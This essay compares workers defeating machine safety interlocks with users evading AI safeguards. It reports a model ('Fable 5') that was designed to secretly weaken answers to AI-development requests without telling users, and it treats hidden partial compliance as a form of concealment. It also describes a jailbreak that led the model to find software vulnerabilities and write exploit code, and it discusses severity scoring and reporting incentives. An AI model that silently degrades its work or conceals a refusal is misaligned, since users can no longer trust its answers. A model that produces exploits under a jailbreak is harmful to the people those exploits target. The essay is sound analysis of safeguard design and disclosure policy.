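
A machine guard keeps a worker's hands away from moving parts, and an interlock stops the machine when she opens the guard. If she defeats the interlock, the machine keeps running with the guard open. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a German study of why workers do this. Its 940 respondents, most of them workplace safety experts, estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices in metalworking firms and temporarily defeated another 23%. These figures are opinions, and the firms' own safety specialists put the combined share lower, at just under a third.

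In the full report from the German accident insurers' association DGUV, about 43% of the reasons respondents gave concerned time: working faster (22%), pressure to perform (14%) and higher output (7%). Respondents also thought that about a third of firms tolerated the practice.

Inspectors then examined 202 cases in detail. Workers had often defeated a guard because they couldn't see the work properly or had too little room. Some machines had modes that nobody could use without defeating a guard. Inspectors notice a missing guard more easily than a change in software, so these cases may not be typical. Many of the machines were modern, so old equipment doesn't explain the cases. According to a press release from DGUV, some suppliers had explained how to defeat the guards and provided the tools.

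DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a later survey of 839 people, covers 2020 to 2022. Respondents estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines. This lower figure does not necessarily show an improvement, because the earlier study counted devices rather than machines and covered only metalworking. In wood and metal firms, the later estimate was 39.6%.

About 45% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15% for devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone reaches in. DGUV says this is because light barriers hinder work less. They may also be harder to defeat, so the comparison doesn't prove that convenience is the cause.

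### Removing the motive first

The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, tells designers to deal with the motive before they make a guard harder to defeat. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. Install the interlock according to the basic requirements.
2. Ask whether anyone would foreseeably want to defeat it. If not, stop there.
3. If so, remove or reduce the motive by changing the design or adding special modes for jobs such as setting up the machine and finding faults.
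4. If a motive remains, make the interlock harder to defeat.

Fortress Safety warns that when designers concentrate on the fourth step, making defeat harder, the problem "just moves elsewhere". The company sells interlocks, so it might be expected to favour that step.

DGUV's research institute developed a method for assessing people's motive for defeating a guard, and the method is now part of the standard. In the web version, DGUV's *MaSeM*, the designer lists every task people do behind each guard and what they would gain by defeating it, such as speed or a better view. According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), the two most important questions are whether the machine's current mode permits the task and whether a worker can do it without defeating a guard. If the answer to either is no, the institute considers the machine unsafe, however small the other benefits of defeating the guard.

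Suppose a packaging machine keeps jamming, and the operator can find the cause only by watching it run. If the machine won't run with the guard open, she has a reason to defeat the interlock. A designer could add a mode that lets a trained worker open the guard and watch the machine move a little at a time. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) says designers must also prevent people from misusing such modes in normal production.

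The same questions are useful for AI safeguards. A programmer whose debugging triggers a classifier is doing work the designer permits, but she may be unable to finish it without rewording her request. That would be a design fault in a machine. A penetration tester needs something closer to a special mode, which verified access can provide. Anthropic removed a common motive for evasion when it updated Fable 5's biology classifier, though it kept a safety margin. Acceptable Ads did the same for people who mainly objected to noisy adverts.

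But a machine guard usually protects the person who bypasses it, whereas a weapons filter protects strangers from a few of the AI's users. Those few will want to evade the filter no matter how convenient it is. An AI designer can therefore remove the motive to evade only for honest users, and still needs the fourth step for everyone else.

### How to word a refusal

Some requests will still need a refusal, and its wording affects how users react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 Americans eight chatbot exchanges each, every one with a role that made the request harmless or malicious. In one, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone who wanted to offend people. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales such as helpfulness and frustration.

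| Reply | What the chatbot did | How participants reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gave everything requested | Best |
| Partial compliance | Gave general information without usable details, and didn't say it was refusing | Best of the four refusals |
| Refusal with an explanation | Declined and gave a reason | In between |
| Redirection | Declined but offered related information | In between |
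| Direct refusal | Declined without elaborating | Worst |

Partial compliance lowered every positive rating less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The participants' roles made almost no difference to the ratings overall. The best predictor of the ratings was how well the reply matched what participants had expected. However, they rated that match themselves, and someone annoyed by a reply may be more likely to call it unexpected.

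A designer can make refusals less annoying without knowing who is honest. But in a study by Zheng and colleagues, participants liked full answers best even when their role was malicious, so satisfaction is a poor guide to which requests are safe to answer. People with a malicious role also reacted worse to a correct refusal than people with a harmless role did to a mistaken one, and the researchers conclude that detecting intent remains valuable.

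The finding about intent is weaker than it appears because the participants were acting. Someone pretending to want offensive jokes loses nothing when a chatbot refuses, and Zheng and colleagues couldn't check whether people stayed in their roles. The replies were also written in advance, so participants couldn't argue or rephrase. The study measured frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again, but not whether people would try to get round a refusal. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about half of those who had tried to do so wanted particular information, which a vague answer doesn't provide.

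Chatbots rarely use partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people dislike least. Zheng and colleagues tested nine models and found it less common than other kinds. They also tested six reward models, which score answers and can be used to train chatbots. These often ranked partial compliance last, so training may be steering chatbots away from it.

A serious drawback of partial compliance is that the user may not realise the chatbot is withholding anything. If she asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix and gets only general advice about fresh air, she may assume she has the full answer. The chatbot could give the general advice and also say what it left out. The closest reply to this in the study was redirection, which people liked less than partial compliance, so they may like partial compliance partly because they don't notice the refusal.

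### Whether to tell the user

Anthropic faced this problem when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its documentation, the model would identify requests for help developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Blocks in cybersecurity and biology were visible.

Researchers objected strongly to the silent weakening. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Others said this made it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases. The company gave way the next evening, saying that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, an older model, and that developers using its API would get a reason for the refusal.

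Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation for making a safeguard invisible. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The company apologised for this choice and said that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

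Anthropic's original reasoning has some merit. An attacker who sees a block can change one word and try again, and he knows he has succeeded when the notice stops appearing. If he gets a poor answer instead, he can't easily tell whether he hit a safeguard or the model made a mistake. Silent safeguards also reduce evasion by honest users in a narrow sense, because people don't try to get around a block they don't know about.

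But an honest user loses more from a silent mistake than from a visible one. She may spend a day testing bad advice, blame her own code, or publish an incorrect comparison of models. She also can't report a mistake she doesn't notice, so Anthropic's estimate of "very few false positives" would be hard for outsiders to check. Once people know that silent weakening exists, anyone who gets a poor answer has reason to suspect it, even if the safeguard affects only one request in a thousand.

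The change didn't satisfy everyone. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick reversal but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely. According to Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that work and let everyone else use it. Such critics can learn the rule from a notice and still object to it.

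### The suspension of Fable 5

Two days after the reversal, every user lost access to Fable 5 because of the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. The jailbreak made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued an export control directive.

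Davison (2026) reports in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* that the order's ban on foreign nationals also covered those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it had to shut everyone out, including people using Fable 5 for harmless tasks such as translating a recipe.

The government cited national security. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic Shuts Down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on US Order*, quotes Anthropic's statement that the government "believes it has become aware of a method of bypassing" Fable 5's safeguards. Torres notes that officials hadn't named any foreign group that might have used it. The headline of Gerke's *Sperre von Fable 5*, on the German site Hardwareluxx, gave the authorities' arguments as espionage and security vulnerabilities.

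Anthropic considers the jailbreak weak because, in its tests, other models could do the same work without it. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The company also says that government researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

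Tech Times pointed out that Amazon invests in Anthropic, hosts its models and now, in effect, regulates it. Those roles don't make Amazon's report wrong. Its researchers had found a real bypass, and reporting it was better than leaving it for an attacker to find.

The case for suspending the model was strongest on the first day. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can beat all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official who hears that Fable 5's safeguards have failed can't immediately know how serious the failure is. But the case weakened once tests showed that older models, which stayed available throughout, could do the same work.

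The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which blocked more coding requests by mistake. Honest users had lost nearly three weeks of access over a bypass that gave attackers little or nothing, and the additional mistaken blocks then gave some of them a new reason to evade safeguards.

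The episode could also discourage researchers from reporting flaws. If a minor flaw can take a model offline, a researcher who relies on that model has a reason not to report the flaw.

### Scoring a bypass

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. In the draft that Anthropic published in July, the levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

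| Axis | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level results that could do severe damage |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
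| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If that score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise she adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which she can raise but not lower. She might raise it if the company can't fix the flaw soon, or if an attacker could combine the flaw with another one.

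Amazon's bypass scores CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests are right, because other widely available models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The capability gain is then zero, even though the method worked on several vulnerabilities. In that case, the new classifier did little for safety, and its main benefit was probably that it helped to get the model back.

A government might dispute the score of zero. Anthropic chose the models for comparison, and a bypass that yields only routine work today may help an attacker find a worse one. The score also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it now scores zero because every scanner detects it. A low score makes sense when defenders already know about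 a flaw. But if several companies' models became able to write dangerous new malware, a jailbreak of any one of them could also score low, even though the public would be in more danger.

The scale rates the technique regardless of the user's purpose. A curious person who finds a jailbreak that works for every kind of cyberattack, but uses it only to get a joke, has still found a critical jailbreak. If she posts it, she also raises its discoverability score.

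### Rewards, bans and penalties

A company also has to decide how to treat people who find jailbreaks. Anthropic has opened a HackerOne channel where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Bounties encourage such reports, but many companies reserve the right in their terms to ban people who evade safeguards, which may deter the same people from reporting.

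Suppose a user stumbles on a flaw. Reporting it would take an hour, which she values at $40. She also fears a 10% chance of losing her account, which is worth $500 to her, so the expected loss is $50. If money is her only motive, she won't report the flaw for less than $90. A believable promise not to ban her would reduce that to $40 and cost the company almost nothing. The figures are invented, but they give a company reason to make this promise before it raises its bounties.

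Large bounties, unlike the promise, pay skilled people to search for flaws. Their searches uncover more flaws but also produce more attempts that look like attacks. Bounties can't always exceed what criminal buyers offer. They work best for people who would rather report a flaw anyway but need some compensation for the effort.

Bans often hurt honest users more than attackers. A novelist may lose years of saved conversations, while a criminal can open another account under a false name. The operator whose platform gave life scientists covert access to Claude returned within days of being banned. Bans can still interrupt an attack, and they work better when opening a new account requires proof of identity. But banning everyone who rewords a refused question would mostly remove honest customers.

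Legal penalties can deter people who would ignore a ban, though they have little effect on a foreign state's hackers. They can also silence researchers, as they did before the Sony BMG scandal. A law that punishes the harm, such as breaking into a company's network, avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the attacker also tricked a chatbot.

Some evidence supports being strict. In DGUV's later survey, workers had defeated safeguards on 33% of machines in firms where managers tolerated it, compared with 22.9% in firms where they didn't. Tolerant managers may also buy worse machines, so tolerance may not explain the whole gap. But when asked what would help, 49% of respondents chose tougher action by management, and 42% chose safeguards that are easier to use.

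An AI company can be strict about the flaw without being strict with everyone who finds it. It could respond like this:

| What the user did | Response to the flaw | Response to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded a harmless question that a classifier had blocked | Correct the classifier | None |
| Found a serious jailbreak and reported it privately | Fix it urgently | Thank or pay her |
| Posted a serious jailbreak for fun | Fix it urgently | Warn her, and suspend her if she does it again |
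| Used a jailbreak to attack someone | Fix it urgently | Ban him and inform the police |

The third case is the hardest. A ban may drive the user to a forum where the company can't see what she posts, but if nothing happens to her, others may think that publishing is acceptable. A warning that includes a private way to report the next flaw gives her a chance to get credit for her skill without showing others how to exploit the flaw. It will work better if the company answers her report promptly, because someone who hears nothing for a month has a reason to go public.
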